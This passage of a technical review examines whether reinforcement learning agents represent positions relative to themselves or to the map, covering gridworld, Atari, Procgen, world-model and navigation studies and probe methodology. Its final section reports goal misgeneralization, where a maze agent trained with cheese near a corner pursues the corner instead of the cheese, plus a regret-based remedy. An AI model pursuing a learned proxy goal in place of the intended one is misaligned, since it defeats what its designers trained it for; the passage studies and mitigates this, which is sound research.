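Earlier experiments used simpler worlds, where it is easier to see why the frame matters. In *Extrapolation in Gridworld Markov-Decision Processes*, Charniak (2020) trained an agent on a 7 × 7 grid with walls around the edge and a single reward. The network was little more than one matrix of weights, which turned the contents of the cells into preferences for the four moves. In every test, the reward was in a cell that had never held it during training. With 16 training layouts, the agent completed 28 percent of test games when it received the fixed grid and 90 percent when the grid was centered on the agent. With a single training layout, it completed 18 and 35 percent, respectively.

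Charniak uses walls to explain the difference. In the fixed grid, an agent next to the left wall might be in cell 15 of the flattened input, or in cell 29 if it stands two rows lower. Learning not to walk into the wall from the first position changes the weights for cell 15, which helps little in the second. In the centered grid, the agent is always in cell 60 and a wall to its left is always in cell 59, so what the network learns about that wall in one position applies in the others. The centered grid has 121 cells instead of 49 because it must fit the whole level wherever the agent stands, but sharing what is learned across positions is worth the extra weights.

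The fixed grid still allowed a good solution. To move toward the reward, a network only needs weights for "move right" that rise with the reward's column and fall with the agent's column. But training gives no direct evidence about rewards in a cell that never held one, so the weights for that cell may not follow this pattern. In the centered grid, a reward in a new cell often appears at an offset from the agent that already occurred in training. The experiment therefore measures what the network learns more than what it can represent.

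Even with centering, the agent had to learn about each of the four directions separately. If it had learned to avoid a wall on its left, it still had to learn to avoid one on its right. Charniak therefore made the network reuse its weights for rotated and mirrored scenes, which raised the completion rate to 100 percent with 16 training layouts and 89 percent with one layout.

In the same year, Ye and colleagues compared the effects of centering, rotation and cropping in games played from pixels. They trained convolutional agents on all left-sided layouts of Simple Zelda and on five levels of each of the other games. The table shows how often the agents won new levels.

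| View | Simple Zelda | Zelda | Solarfox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0% | 0.4% | 49.0% |
| Rotated | 70.5% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| Centered | 3.8% | 1.0% | 86.1% |
| Centered and rotated | 49.0% | 0.9% | 55.1% |
| Centered and cropped | 14.9% | 5.2% | 90.7% |
| Centered, cropped and rotated | 62.9% | 22.0% | 86.4% |

In Solarfox, players must stay close to diamonds and away from bullets and the edges of the map, so they mostly need relative positions, and centering alone helped greatly. In Simple Zelda, the key and door switch sides between training and test. Centering doesn't change which direction is left, so it doesn't remove a learned habit of going left. Rotation does, because the character starts each episode facing a random direction, so the key can appear on any side of the rotated image. A network with an agent-centered view can therefore stop relying on particular places but still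 rely on a particular direction.

In the full Zelda game, which adds walls and enemies, only the combination of all three changes had much effect. Ye and colleagues suggest that a small patch around the character looks similar from one level to the next, whereas five complete levels are easy to memorize. In a fourth game, Boulderdash, the win rate never exceeded 1 percent with any view, and the agents struggled even on the training levels.

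Cropping changes the frame of the input and also hides part of the level. Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) separated these two effects in *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent*. Their agent followed written instructions in a 9 × 9 room, such as to put a picture frame on the bed. It practiced finding ten objects but practiced putting only three of them on the bed. It was then tested on putting the other seven there. It succeeded in 40 percent of test trials with a fixed view of the room and in 60 percent with a 5 × 5 view that scrolled with the agent, although its training accuracy was lower with the scrolling view (93 percent instead of 99).

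Hill and colleagues tested whether the scrolling view helped because its smaller size forced the agent to remember things. They enlarged the view until the whole room was always visible, and the agent still succeeded in 64 percent of trials. They also tested whether the fixed view was harder because a carried object hid the agent, but making the agent visible behind the object brought no improvement. They conclude that the agent benefits from always appearing at the same place in the picture, whether or not that place is the center. With only five training runs per condition, the size of the effect is uncertain.

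### Why the map sometimes helps

In *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Labash, Aru and colleagues, 2020), the better frame depended on the question. In the study's task, which imitates an experiment with chimpanzees, the network controls a subordinate monkey that can eat a piece of food for a reward of 1,000 but loses 1,000 if a dominant monkey can see the food. The researchers sized the grids so that the networks for both frames had the same number of weights.

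They first trained networks with supervised learning to judge, from the opening scene alone, whether the dominant monkey could see the food. With map-level input, accuracy passed 90 percent after four passes through the training data. With agent-centered input, it reached only about 83 percent after 20. The answer depends on where the food is relative to the dominant monkey and which way that monkey faces, not on where the subordinate is. On the map, moving the subordinate changes only its own entry and what it can see. In the agent-centered input, each starting row for the subordinate puts the food and the dominant monkey in different cells, so the network has to learn the same relation in many more places.

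The order of the two kinds of input reversed once the subordinate had to walk to the food. Labash and colleagues combined each kind of input with either compass moves, such as "north", or moves relative to the monkey's heading, such as "forward". Only the agent with both agent-centered input and agent-centered actions learned the task well. It ate the food in 93 percent of the cases where eating was safe and left it alone in 99 percent of the others.

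When food is straight ahead, this agent can choose "forward". If its actions were compass moves, it would also need to know which way it is facing, which the agent-centered input doesn't include, so it would have to keep track of its turns in memory. With map-level input and heading-relative actions, the network has to combine the food's position with the monkey's own position and heading before it can choose. With map-level input and compass moves, it doesn't need the heading, but it still has to compare the two positions. The network had only one convolutional layer, with six filters, to help with this.

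Only one of the four kinds of agent performed the task well, but the researchers could tell from the activations of three kinds whether the dominant monkey saw the food. This suggests that a large part of the difficulty was turning this information into moves.

An older experiment also failed because of the agent's actions. *The Thing That We Tried Didn't Work Very Well* (Finney, Gardiol and Oates, 2013) describes work from 2002 on an agent that had to uncover and pick up a green block. One version of the agent received a full description with a name for every block. Another received descriptions relative to its own attention, such as the color of the block it was looking at. The researchers expected the second version to learn faster, because the same description fits any block. It learned more slowly, and adding another block made it do even worse.

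The agent could see only what it was attending to, and a random exploratory action could move its attention elsewhere, which completely changed the result of "pick up". When Finney and colleagues changed "pick up" so that it always took the top block of the stack, the attention-based agent learned as fast as the other agent in the smaller world and slightly faster in the larger one. An agent-centered code for a fully visible scene avoids this problem because it leaves out only the agent's place on the map, but a cropped or first-person view may not avoid it.

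### The task and actions shape the internal code

In *Navigation task and action space drive the emergence of egocentric and allocentric spatial representations*, Vijayabaskaran and Cheng (2022) examined the representations that formed inside their agent's network, whereas the earlier experiments changed the input and measured performance. The agent always received first-person pictures of a square room with differently colored walls. In the guidance task, it had to reach a fixed, unmarked place in the room. In the aiming task, it had to reach a red cylinder that moved every ten trials.

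The agent could use compass actions, which let it move and turn in six compass directions, or heading-relative actions, which let it go forward and turn left or right. When both sets were available, it came to prefer compass actions for the fixed place and heading-relative actions for the cylinder. The researchers then trained agents with only one set of actions and examined the 50 units in the layer before the output. They called a unit place-like if it was active in one part of the room whichever way the agent faced, and an egocentric vector unit if it was active when something lay at a particular distance and direction from the agent.

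| Task | Compass actions | Heading-relative actions |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a fixed, unmarked place | Place-like units | No place-like units, and vector units did not persist |
| Reach a visible cylinder | Few place-like units, far fewer vector units | Mostly vector units |

A map-level code appeared when the goal was a place and the actions were fixed directions, while an agent-centered code dominated when the goal was a visible object and the actions were relative to the agent's heading. All four agents learned their tasks from the same kind of picture, so the observation frame did not determine the internal code, and neither did the task or the actions alone.

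The type of action also affected generalization. In the guidance task, both kinds of agent learned at a similar speed, but agents with heading-relative actions did worse from new starting points, and their disadvantage grew with the size of the room. In the aiming task, agents with compass actions did worse with new cylinder positions, especially after the researchers removed walls and lights that could serve as landmarks.

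To test whether the units mattered, Vijayabaskaran and Cheng added noise to them. In the guidance task with compass actions, disturbing the place-like units harmed performance most. In the aiming task, disturbing any type of unit greatly harmed performance, so this method detected no special role for the vector units. The unit labels also depend on thresholds, and many units fell into mixed categories, such as those active in one place, but only when the agent faced a certain way.

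These results help with predictions about other games, but the maze-solving mouse remains uncertain because the cheese resembles the cylinder, while the corner it was always near during training resembles the unmarked place.

An agent can also use both frames at once. In *Composing egocentric and allocentric maps for flexible navigation* (Shani and Dayan, 2026), a simple linear agent learns to predict both which places on a 20 × 20 map its actions will lead to and which local views it will encounter. It chooses a move by adding the values from the two sets of predictions. The map-level values rose smoothly toward the reward, mostly regardless of barriers, and the agent-centered part lowered the value of heading into them.

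After every 1,000 episodes, the barriers and the reward moved. The combined agent quickly found good routes again, while an agent with only the map kept getting caught in new barriers and avoided places where old ones had been. The benefit shrank when the worlds had less local structure in common, and also when the agent saw farther, probably because fewer situations then looked alike. Shani and Dayan gave their agent both codes, so the result shows how the two can complement each other, but not that a deep network would develop them by itself.

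### What a collapse says about the internal frame

Changing the input frame shows which frame makes a task easier to learn and which makes the result easier to transfer. If a network given map-level positions had learned to convert them completely and reliably to agent-centered positions, converting them in advance would have brought little benefit. The large gaps in Asterix and Tag therefore suggest that the map-level networks learned the conversion poorly, at least within the available training. The gaps don't show which layers used which representation.

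It is tempting to read the collapse under shifted scenes as proof that a network's responses belong to particular places. The shift does show that the network's choices depend on absolute position in some way, because all the relative positions are unchanged. But the dependence need not involve the goal. Suppose a network decides between left and right with the score

s = (g − a) + 0.5w − 5,

where g is the goal's column, a the agent's and w the column of a fixed wall, and a positive score means "right". During training the wall is always at column 10, so the last two terms cancel and the network simply heads for the goal. Now the whole scene shifts 20 columns to the right. The wall is at column 30, and the last two terms add up to 10. If the goal is five columns to the left of the agent, the score is 5, and the agent moves right, away from the goal. The network contains a perfect agent-centered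 code for the goal and fails anyway, because training never penalized its sensitivity to the wall.

The pixel network's 88 percent loss could also occur with either a map-level or an agent-centered code in the convolutional layers. Convolutional activations largely move with the picture, so after the shift, a channel that marks the goal would still mark it, and a channel that detects an offset between character and goal would still detect it. In both cases, the activations would reach the fully connected layer through weights trained for other positions, which could explain the loss.

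A more specific behavioral test would move only the character and its target, both by the same amount, and leave the walls and borders in place. In Asterix, for example, the pair could appear on a different platform, where both had been in training but never in that arrangement. Failure would be better evidence that the network had learned its response separately for each place, because every object would be in a familiar place. Success would show that the response carries over from place to place, but a network could achieve this by storing their two map positions and comparing them just before it chooses a move.

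## Reading positions out of Atari, Procgen and navigation agents

To find out what a trained network stores, researchers usually train probes on its activations. Probes have recovered positions from Atari networks and from agents that navigate cities and houses. But a successful probe is weaker evidence about the network's frame of reference than it seems, because map positions and offsets from the agent are easy to convert into each other.

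### The subtraction problem

Suppose again that the mouse is at column 2, row 3 and the cheese at column 6, row 5, and let h be the list of activations in some layer. One linear probe reads the cheese's column from h, and another reads the mouse's column:

g = w_g · h + b_g = 6

a = w_a · h + b_a = 2

Subtracting the second from the first gives

g − a = (w_g − w_a) · h + (b_g − b_a) = 4,

which is also a linear probe, with the weights w_g − w_a. The rows give 5 − 3 = 2 in the same way. A linear probe can therefore read the offset (4, 2) from any layer that yields both map positions linearly, even if nothing in the network computes the offset. The reverse also holds. If a layer stores the mouse's position and the offset, a probe can add them to get the cheese's map position.

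A probe can pass both tests even on the input. If the picture has one channel for the mouse and one for the cheese, a probe that weights each cheese cell by its column number returns the cheese's column, 6. If the probe also weights each mouse cell by the negative of its column number, it returns the cheese's column minus the mouse's, which is 4.

Probe results are even harder to interpret when the goal rarely moves. If the cheese is always at (6, 5), its offset from the mouse is (6, 5) minus the mouse's position, so a probe can predict the offset perfectly from a network that stores only the mouse's position. Probes for the goal therefore need data in which the mouse and the cheese move independently.

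### Controls that narrow the answer

A useful control is to test the probe with the agent in a position absent from the probe's training data. Suppose researchers train two probes on mazes where the cheese's position varies but the mouse is always at (2, 3). They then test both with the mouse at (5, 3) and the cheese at (6, 5), so the correct offset is (1, 2).

| What the layer stores about the cheese | Answer of the map-position probe | Answer of the offset probe |
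|---|---|---|
| Its place on the map | (6, 5), correct | (4, 2), wrong |
| Its offset from the mouse | (3, 5), wrong | (1, 2), correct |

If the mouse stays fixed during training, the two codes differ only by a constant, so each probe can learn its task from either code. When the mouse is then moved, the probe's errors show which code it was using. If the layer stores both codes equally strongly, a probe that favors small weights will use half of each, and the map-position probe will output (4.5, 5). The test doesn't work if the mouse appears everywhere during training, because the probe can then learn to subtract the mouse's position.

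Researchers can also apply one small probe, with the same weights, to every cell of a convolutional layer. The probe might test whether the cheese is at that cell, or whether it is four cells to the right and two up. Because its weights don't vary by cell, it cannot assign column numbers to the cells by itself, as a probe of the whole layer can. Researchers later used such probes on a Sokoban network.

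Two other comparisons show whether training produced the position code. Probes on an untrained network with the same architecture measure how much position information the architecture passes on without training, and probes on the raw input measure how much was available before any processing. None of these controls shows that the network uses the code, because showing that requires an intervention.

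### Screen coordinates in Atari

Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, created a set of labels that researchers still use. An Atari console has only 128 bytes of working memory, where the game's program keeps the positions of objects. Anand and colleagues studied annotated versions of the programs to find which byte holds each variable. They obtained 308 variables in 22 games, of which 190 are horizontal or vertical screen positions. The rest are scores, clocks, remaining lives and details of particular games, such as which bricks are left in Breakout. None of the variables gives an object's position relative to the player.

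For each variable, they trained a linear classifier to choose among the 256 values that a byte can take. They scored it with F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. They were mainly interested in networks that learn from game images without rewards, the best of which learned to match image patches across successive frames and reached an average of 0.68. An untrained convolutional network reached 0.44, and always guessing the most common value gave 0.14. Much of what the classifiers recovered was therefore available without training the network.

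In an appendix, Anand and colleagues also probed agents that had learned to play with PPO. Probes on these agents' features scored 0.27 on average, compared with 0.38 for probes on an untrained network given the same frames. The trained features did worse in 20 of the 22 games, tied in Asteroids and did better only in Tennis. In Pong, the PPO agent reached the maximum game score of 21, but the probes on its features scored 0.09.

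The Pong agent may still have had information about the ball. The classifier's score counts near misses as errors, so features that locate the ball to within two pixels could still score close to zero. Pong also requires little more than moving the paddle toward the ball's height, so a policy could encode the difference between the two heights without encoding either object's screen coordinates. A probe for the ball's height relative to the paddle would have tested this, but Anand and colleagues did not train one, and they called their results on trained agents preliminary.

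### World models of Breakout and Pong

In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) used the same memory labels to probe two networks that predict future frames of a game. IRIS compresses each 64 × 64 image into a 4 × 4 grid of 16 tokens and predicts the next tokens with a transformer. DIAMOND generates the next image by gradually removing noise. Its layers reduce the resolution to a bottleneck and then restore it, with shortcuts that carry detail around the bottleneck.

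The table shows the best linear probe results for Breakout. The score is R², where 1 is a perfect prediction, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score is worse than that.

| Source of the activations | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 |
| Untrained network | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 |
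| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 |

A linear probe can read the paddle's position almost perfectly from the raw pixels, so both world models only had to preserve it. Without this raw-input baseline, their advantage over the untrained network would make it seem that they had learned to represent the paddle.

The ball's position is better evidence of learning, because the probe on pixels failed to find it. Some of that failure may be overfitting, since each image has 12,288 color values and each probe learned from only 8,000 frames. In IRIS, a probe on the component that turns images into tokens scored 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer raised this only to 0.85. In Pong, which has a simpler picture, linear probes on both models reached about 0.97 for the ball.

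DIAMOND also shows that a network can encode a position in a form that a linear probe cannot read. In one of its later layers, a linear probe for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout scored −0.27, while a small neural network trained on the same activations scored 0.91. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a particular representation.

Zhang tested only positions in screen coordinates. The ball's offset from the paddle can also be read from IRIS by subtracting one position from the other, but its R² would depend on how well the agent plays. Suppose the horizontal positions of the ball and the paddle have the same variance V. With R² = 0.85 for the ball and a nearly perfect reading of the paddle, the offset's error variance is about 0.15V. If the two positions are unrelated, the offset has variance 2V, and its R² is 1 − 0.15/2 = 0.93. If the paddle follows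 the ball with a correlation of 0.9, the offset's variance is 0.2V, and its R² falls to 1 − 0.15/0.2 = 0.25. The activations contain the same amount of information about the ball in both cases, so a lower R² in one frame of reference does not show that the network mainly encodes positions in the other.

Zhang then intervened on the sixth of IRIS's ten transformer layers by adding a multiple of a probe's weight direction to the activations:

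h′ = h + α · w/|w|.

Larger values of α changed the predicted tokens more, with correlations of at least 0.96. At α = 40, the change was about 16 times as large for the paddle direction as for the ball directions. Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations. The experiment measured how much the predictions changed, but not whether the predicted ball or paddle moved in the intended direction. Larger disturbances in almost any direction would tend to change the predictions more, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions.

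Zhang averaged the attention of each of the 40 attention heads over many frames. Some heads concentrated on particular regions of the screen, and the four most selective favored different regions. This analysis has a similar limit, because averaging reveals heads that attend to a fixed region but blurs the pattern of a head that follows the ball around the screen. Zhang also replaced tokens one at a time. In Breakout, replacing the top-left token, which covers part of the score and bricks, had the largest effect, changing about half of the predicted tokens.

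Even a complete explanation of how these world models work would not apply directly to policies. A world model that predicts the next image has to put the ball at the right place on the screen, so its task requires screen coordinates by the end of the computation, whereas a policy only has to output a move.

### Features in CoinRun

In CoinRun, the camera follows the character, so a position on the screen is also an offset from the character. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined a network that failed about one in 200 levels. The network had five convolutional layers and no memory. Two small squares in the top left of each image showed the character's velocity.

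The researchers first computed how much each activation contributed to the network's estimate of future reward, then looked for combinations of channels that accounted for most of these contributions. In the third convolutional layer, they found features that responded to coins, buzzsaws, enemies and the ends of platforms. Each cell in this layer responds to a window 24 pixels wide, which is too narrow to cover both the character and a coin on the far side of the screen. If the view is centered on the character, the later fully connected layers can still compute the coin's position relative to the character from which cell responds to the coin.

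The same feature could respond to different things at different positions on the screen. For each position, Hilton and colleagues searched for the image that most activated a feature there. The coin feature responded to coins in the right half of the screen, the only half where they appear. In the top left, it responded to a white velocity square, which means that the character is moving right at full speed. Adding up the whole channel to measure "coin" would therefore mix the coin with the character's speed. Other features responded to the edges of the screen, which fits the evidence that convolutional networks detect image borders.

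To check their labels, the researchers edited the next layer's weights to ignore a chosen feature, then tested each edited network on 10,000 levels. Removing the buzzsaw feature raised the share of levels lost to buzzsaws from 0.37 to 12.76 percent and barely affected other failures. Making the buzzsaws invisible to the original network raised that share to 32.20 percent, so the network must also detect buzzsaws in other ways. Because the edit removed the feature at every position, it confirms what the feature detects but doesn't test how the network uses the object's position.

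These methods also have trouble separating the coin from the end of the level, because the coin and a long wall always appear there together. Hilton and colleagues give an example in which the estimated chance of success should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. A network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The two networks would give the same total in training but respond differently to a coin in another place.

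The researchers found more interpretable features in networks trained on more levels. Two researchers judged 4 to 53 percent of the features interpretable with 100 training levels, depending on the rater and the training run, and 70 to 96 percent with 100,000 levels. The researchers describe these ratings as subjective and their explanation, that diverse training produces interpretable features, as highly unproven. The networks trained on 100 levels completed almost all of those levels but only 62 to 64 percent of new ones. In one of these networks, the estimated value rose smoothly through a level and depended on irrelevant background objects, as if the network had memorized how much of the level remained. Progress through a particular level is map-level information, which a network can apparently recover from familiar scenery even when the camera follows the character.

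### What the actor and the critic keep

Many reinforcement learning agents have two outputs. The actor chooses moves, and the critic estimates future reward, which helps train the actor. Both often use the same earlier layers, so a probe on those layers may recover a position that only the critic uses. Hilton and colleagues' analysis of CoinRun leaves this possibility open, because they selected features mainly by their effect on the critic's estimate.

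In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) trained Procgen agents with separate networks for the actor and critic. They measured mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The table compares each separate network with a shared one for agents trained with PPO.

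| Information in the features about | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| Future reward | +37% | +41% |
| The action taken between two successive observations | +23% | −48% |
| Which features come next | −96% | +324% |

For example, in an open room of a maze, a mouse at (2, 3) with cheese at (6, 5) can move right, and so can a mouse at (1, 1) with cheese at (5, 1). An actor can treat these situations as identical, but a critic has to distinguish them, because the cheese is six steps away in the first and four in the second. Neither output strictly needs the cheese's position in either coordinate frame. In the most compressed case, the actor's features need to hold only the correct move, and the critic's only the expected reward. Real networks retain more, but a position may be easier to decode from the critic or from earlier layers than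 from the actor's last layers.

Garcin and colleagues did not measure positions or offsets, so their results don't show which frame either network used. A network must identify a level to memorize places on its map, so the critic may be more likely than the actor to hold map-level knowledge of particular levels. The researchers also proved an upper bound on the gap between the actor's performance on training levels and on all levels. This bound rises with the amount of information about the level in the actor's features.

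The researchers also used the observations as an input baseline. The separate actor's features contained more information about future reward, even though they weren't trained to predict it, but so did the observations. The share of this information that the actor extracted had not changed significantly. The researchers attribute the increase to the critic, which influences how the actor learns and therefore which situations it visits. A higher probe score after a change in training can thus reflect different data rather than a different internal representation.

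### Both frames in a city navigator

An agent that sees its surroundings from street level has to build any map in memory. In *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map*, Mirowski, Grimes and colleagues (2018) trained agents on Google Street View images of New York, London and Paris. An agent could turn left or right or move forward, and had to reach a series of destinations up to several kilometers away. It received each destination as a list of numbers based on the destination's distances to fixed landmarks. This description is map-level because it stays the same as the agent moves.

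The agent had two LSTMs. The first received the destination and the processed images, and passed a summary of 64 numbers to the second. The second chose the actions and never received the destination directly. The researchers hoped that this would make the first LSTM convert the map-level destination into a direction relative to the agent. To test this, they trained small neural networks to decode three quantities from the first LSTM's 256 units: the agent's map position, the destination's map position, and the direction to the destination relative to the agent's heading.

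The first two decoders produced noisy but recognizable positions along three routes to St Paul's Cathedral in London. The average error for the relative direction was about 60 degrees, compared with 90 for random guesses. The memory therefore held some information in both frames, but the agent-centered direction could be decoded only roughly.

The subtraction problem also arises here, but the calculation is nonlinear. An agent at (2, 3) whose destination is (6, 5) must go four units east and two north, which is 63 degrees clockwise from north. If it faces north, the destination is 63 degrees to its right, and if it faces east, the destination is 27 degrees to its left. A decoder with a hidden layer could learn roughly this calculation from the two map positions and the heading. The heading was probably available, because the researchers had also trained the first LSTM to predict it. An error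 of 60 degrees could therefore come from a decoder that does this conversion badly, even if the memory is purely map-level.

The result is also compatible with an agent-centered code elsewhere in the network. Mirowski and colleagues did not report decoding from the 64-number summary or from the second LSTM, where they expected relative directions to appear. The straight-line direction may also be the wrong quantity to look for, because the best street to take often leads in a different direction.

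The researchers trained an agent on four parts of Manhattan, froze its image-processing layers and second LSTM, and trained only a new first LSTM on the Wall Street area. The agent did about as well there as one trained on all five areas together. This is indirect evidence that the summary contains directions such as "turn left", which mean the same in every area. But the new LSTM could also have learned to imitate whatever format the frozen second LSTM was trained on.

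In another test, Mirowski and colleagues excluded a quarter of the possible destinations from training. When the excluded areas were squares about 250 meters wide, the agent failed to reach 11 percent of the new destinations. When they were about a kilometer wide, it failed to reach 38 percent, but it still covered half the distance to its destination in a similar number of steps. The agent apparently had rough information about where an unfamiliar destination was but lacked the detail for the final approach.

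The city agent has a goal at a fixed place and takes actions relative to its heading. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng found neither place-like units nor lasting vector units for this combination, so a weak or mixed result in the city is not surprising.

### Navigation without sight

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) studied agents without vision in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*. The agents moved through virtual copies of real houses and received only the destination's coordinates, their own position and heading, their previous action, and a signal for being close to the destination. All coordinates were relative to the episode's starting point. This coordinate system is map-level in this report's sense because its origin stays fixed as the agent moves, although Wijmans and colleagues call it agent-centric.

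The agents reached 95 percent of destinations in unfamiliar houses, mostly by following walls. Without memory, they almost always failed. The choice of coordinates affected what agents learned. An agent trained in a single house with a permanent coordinate system memorized the shortest paths there and failed completely in other houses.

To find out what an agent's memory contained, the researchers waited until it had reached its destination and then copied its memory into a second agent starting the same journey. The second agent scored 85 percent and the first 63 percent on a measure where 100 percent means always arriving by the shortest path. The fairer comparison is with second agents that started with an empty memory or the memory of an untrained network, which scored about 13 points lower than the one with the trained memory. The copied memory worked equally well for the return journey,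 and the second agent took shortcuts through places the first had never visited. This would be hard to explain if the memory were only a recording of the first agent's moves.

The researchers also trained a decoder on the agent's final memory to draw a floor plan of the area within 2.5 meters of the places the agent had visited. The overlap between the predicted and true plans averaged 32.5 percent of their combined area with a trained agent's memory and 12.5 percent with an untrained agent's. The decoder had learned about houses from other examples and often drew a second wall parallel to the one the agent had followed, so its plans reflected both the agent's memory and the decoder's training.

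Another decoder recovered the agent's earlier positions as displacements from its current one. For positions 100 steps in the past, the average error was 1.0 meter, compared with 3.2 meters when the researchers supplied a memory from a different journey. The errors were larger for detours that had led nowhere, so the memory was selective. As in the city, researchers decoded the same memory in two frames, a fixed floor plan and displacements from the agent. Because the agent receives its current position at every step, adding or subtracting that position could convert either frame into the other.

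The results were less clear for agents that could see. With a depth camera, maps decoded from an untrained network's memory overlapped slightly more with the true floor plan than maps decoded from a trained network's memory (42.9 versus 40.1 percent). The trained network scored higher on a different accuracy measure (61.8 versus 53.1 percent). Wijmans and colleagues suggest that easier tasks allow simpler solutions than a map. An agent with a camera can also look at a wall instead of remembering it.

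### Comparing the frames directly

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, made a more direct comparison. Their agents searched for food and water in a 96 × 96 world while avoiding predators, and saw only a 9 × 11 patch at a time. They trained separate linear decoders on the agent's 512 memory units, one for coordinates relative to the starting point and one for those relative to the agent's body. They trained each decoder on the first 75 percent of an episode and tested it on the rest.

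Splitting an episode by time guards against some overfitting, but many of the same positions could still appear in both the training and test data, because these agents explored widely at first and later returned to places where they had found food. A stricter test would exclude an entire region of the world from the decoder's training and then test the decoder there.

Some of the agents were also trained to predict their own position relative to the starting point, so a readable map position in those agents is partly a product of that training. Without this extra objective, performance fell in large worlds but not in small ones. Simmons-Edler and colleagues attribute the fall to the agents' inability to keep track of where they were. Agents trained without the objective would be better for comparing agent-centered and map-level codes, because the researchers would not have trained either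 code into the memory.

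## Editing the goal's position inside a maze network

In 2023, Mini and colleagues edited positions inside the maze network, rather than only decoding them, and watched how the mouse's behavior changed. They believed they were the first to pinpoint a goal representation inside a trained policy network. This is an early result about one small network. It also bears on whether the network represents positions relative to the mouse or to the maze, because the researchers kept several edits fixed while the mouse was in different places.

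### A network trained on cheese in a corner

The network comes from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their formal definition of goal misgeneralization compares two explanations of the path τ that a network takes through a level. One is the probability p_agt(τ) of that path, averaged over agents that pursue many different rewards. The other is its probability p_dev(τ), averaged over policies that nobody optimized for anything. A network misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment although, on average,

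p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

In the first version of the maze experiment, the cheese was always in the top-right corner during training. When the cheese was later put in random places, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. Other networks were then trained with the cheese anywhere in a top-right region of n × n squares. Networks trained with larger regions were better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they still used location as a stand-in for the cheese until the region was quite large.

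Mini and colleagues mainly studied the network with a 5 × 5 region, one of 15 that Langosco and colleagues had trained on 100,000 mazes each. This network has 15 layers and no memory, and it receives a fixed view of the whole maze.

In the comments on the team's online post, team member Alex Turner (TurnTrout) argued that a common account of goal misgeneralization fits the 1 × 1 network but not the 5 × 5 one. In that account, several goals earn full reward in training and the network happens to learn the wrong one. But a mouse that went to the 5 × 5 region and stopped there would often miss the cheese, so "go to the corner region" would not have earned full reward. Turner concluded that training had produced several goals, each of which becomes stronger in different situations.

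Langosco and colleagues also distinguish learned places from learned directions. They classify the maze network's goal as a location, the top-right corner. A fixed direction is a less plausible goal for this network, because a mouse that only moved up and right would get stuck in dead ends. For a CoinRun network trained with the coin always at the far right, further tests suggested the goal was "move right" rather than "move to the wall at the end". Only that network's critic had learned the location.

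Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) later examined how rare mazes that distinguish the cheese from the corner have to be for this problem to arise. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, they analyzed a similar game in which the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. Suppose that returns range from 0 to 1 and that training stops within ε of the best possible average. If the corner and the cheese call for different behavior in at most a fraction ε of mazes, training can end with a policy that seeks only the corner. With ε = 0.01, for example, a policy that ignores the cheese in 1 percent of mazes loses at most 0.01 of its average return.

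Abdel Sadek and colleagues' remedy is to train on mazes with high regret, which is the gap between the policy's return and the best possible return in the same maze. If a policy ignores the cheese, regret is highest in mazes where the cheese is away from the corner, so the policy trains on those mazes much more often. They proved that approximately minimizing the worst-case regret rules out goal misgeneralization. In their experiments, current versions of the method were more robust than ordinary training but still failed in some cases.

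### Where the mouse goes at a fork

The mazes have no loops, so there is exactly one shortest path between any two squares. Mini and colleagues define the decision square as the place where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the top-right corner. They ran the network on 10,000 random mazes and discarded those that had no decision square or had the cheese in the top-right 5 × 5 region. In the remaining 5,239 mazes, they tried to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese.

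A logistic regression using three distances predicted the outcome correctly 82.4 percent of the time, compared with 71.4 percent for always predicting success. Success was less likely at greater distances. The table shows the effect of leaving each distance out of the regression.

| Distances in the regression | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without the straight-line distance from cheese to top-right corner | 75.9% |
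| Without the number of steps from decision square to cheese | 81.9% |
| Without the straight-line distance from decision square to cheese | 81.7% |

There is only weak evidence for Mini and colleagues' conclusion that being visually close to the cheese makes the mouse more likely to pursue it. They base this on the effect of straight-line distance from the decision square, which wouldn't matter once the number of steps was known if the network's behavior depended only on how quickly the mouse could reach the cheese. But leaving this distance out of the regression lowers accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, and the team found that including it didn't help in certain regressions on a second set of mazes. They also fitted the same regression to the 13 networks trained with regions from 3 × 3 to 15 × 15. Greater straight-line distance from the decision square made success less likely in only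 nine of them, while the other two distances had the expected effect in all 13.

The cheese's distance from the corner has the clearest effect, and it is a map-level quantity because it doesn't depend on where the mouse is. In one maze, the mouse made a four-square detour to fetch cheese on its way to the corner, but in another, where the cheese was near the start, it did not make a two-square detour. Image borders and the fully connected layer near the end both give the network information about absolute position, even though convolution applies the same filter everywhere.

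In some mazes the mouse stops well below the top-right region without reaching the cheese, so even "cheese or corner" simplifies what the network learned.

More recent work has studied which objects networks seek after training on one goal and then another. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents in 8 × 8 mazes to reach objects of particular colors and shapes. They then placed two objects in each test maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They gave each object a score, so that the probability of choosing A over B is

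σ(score(A) − score(B)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice for 89.7 percent of the pairs left out of the fit. Preferences from the first stage of training often persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked.

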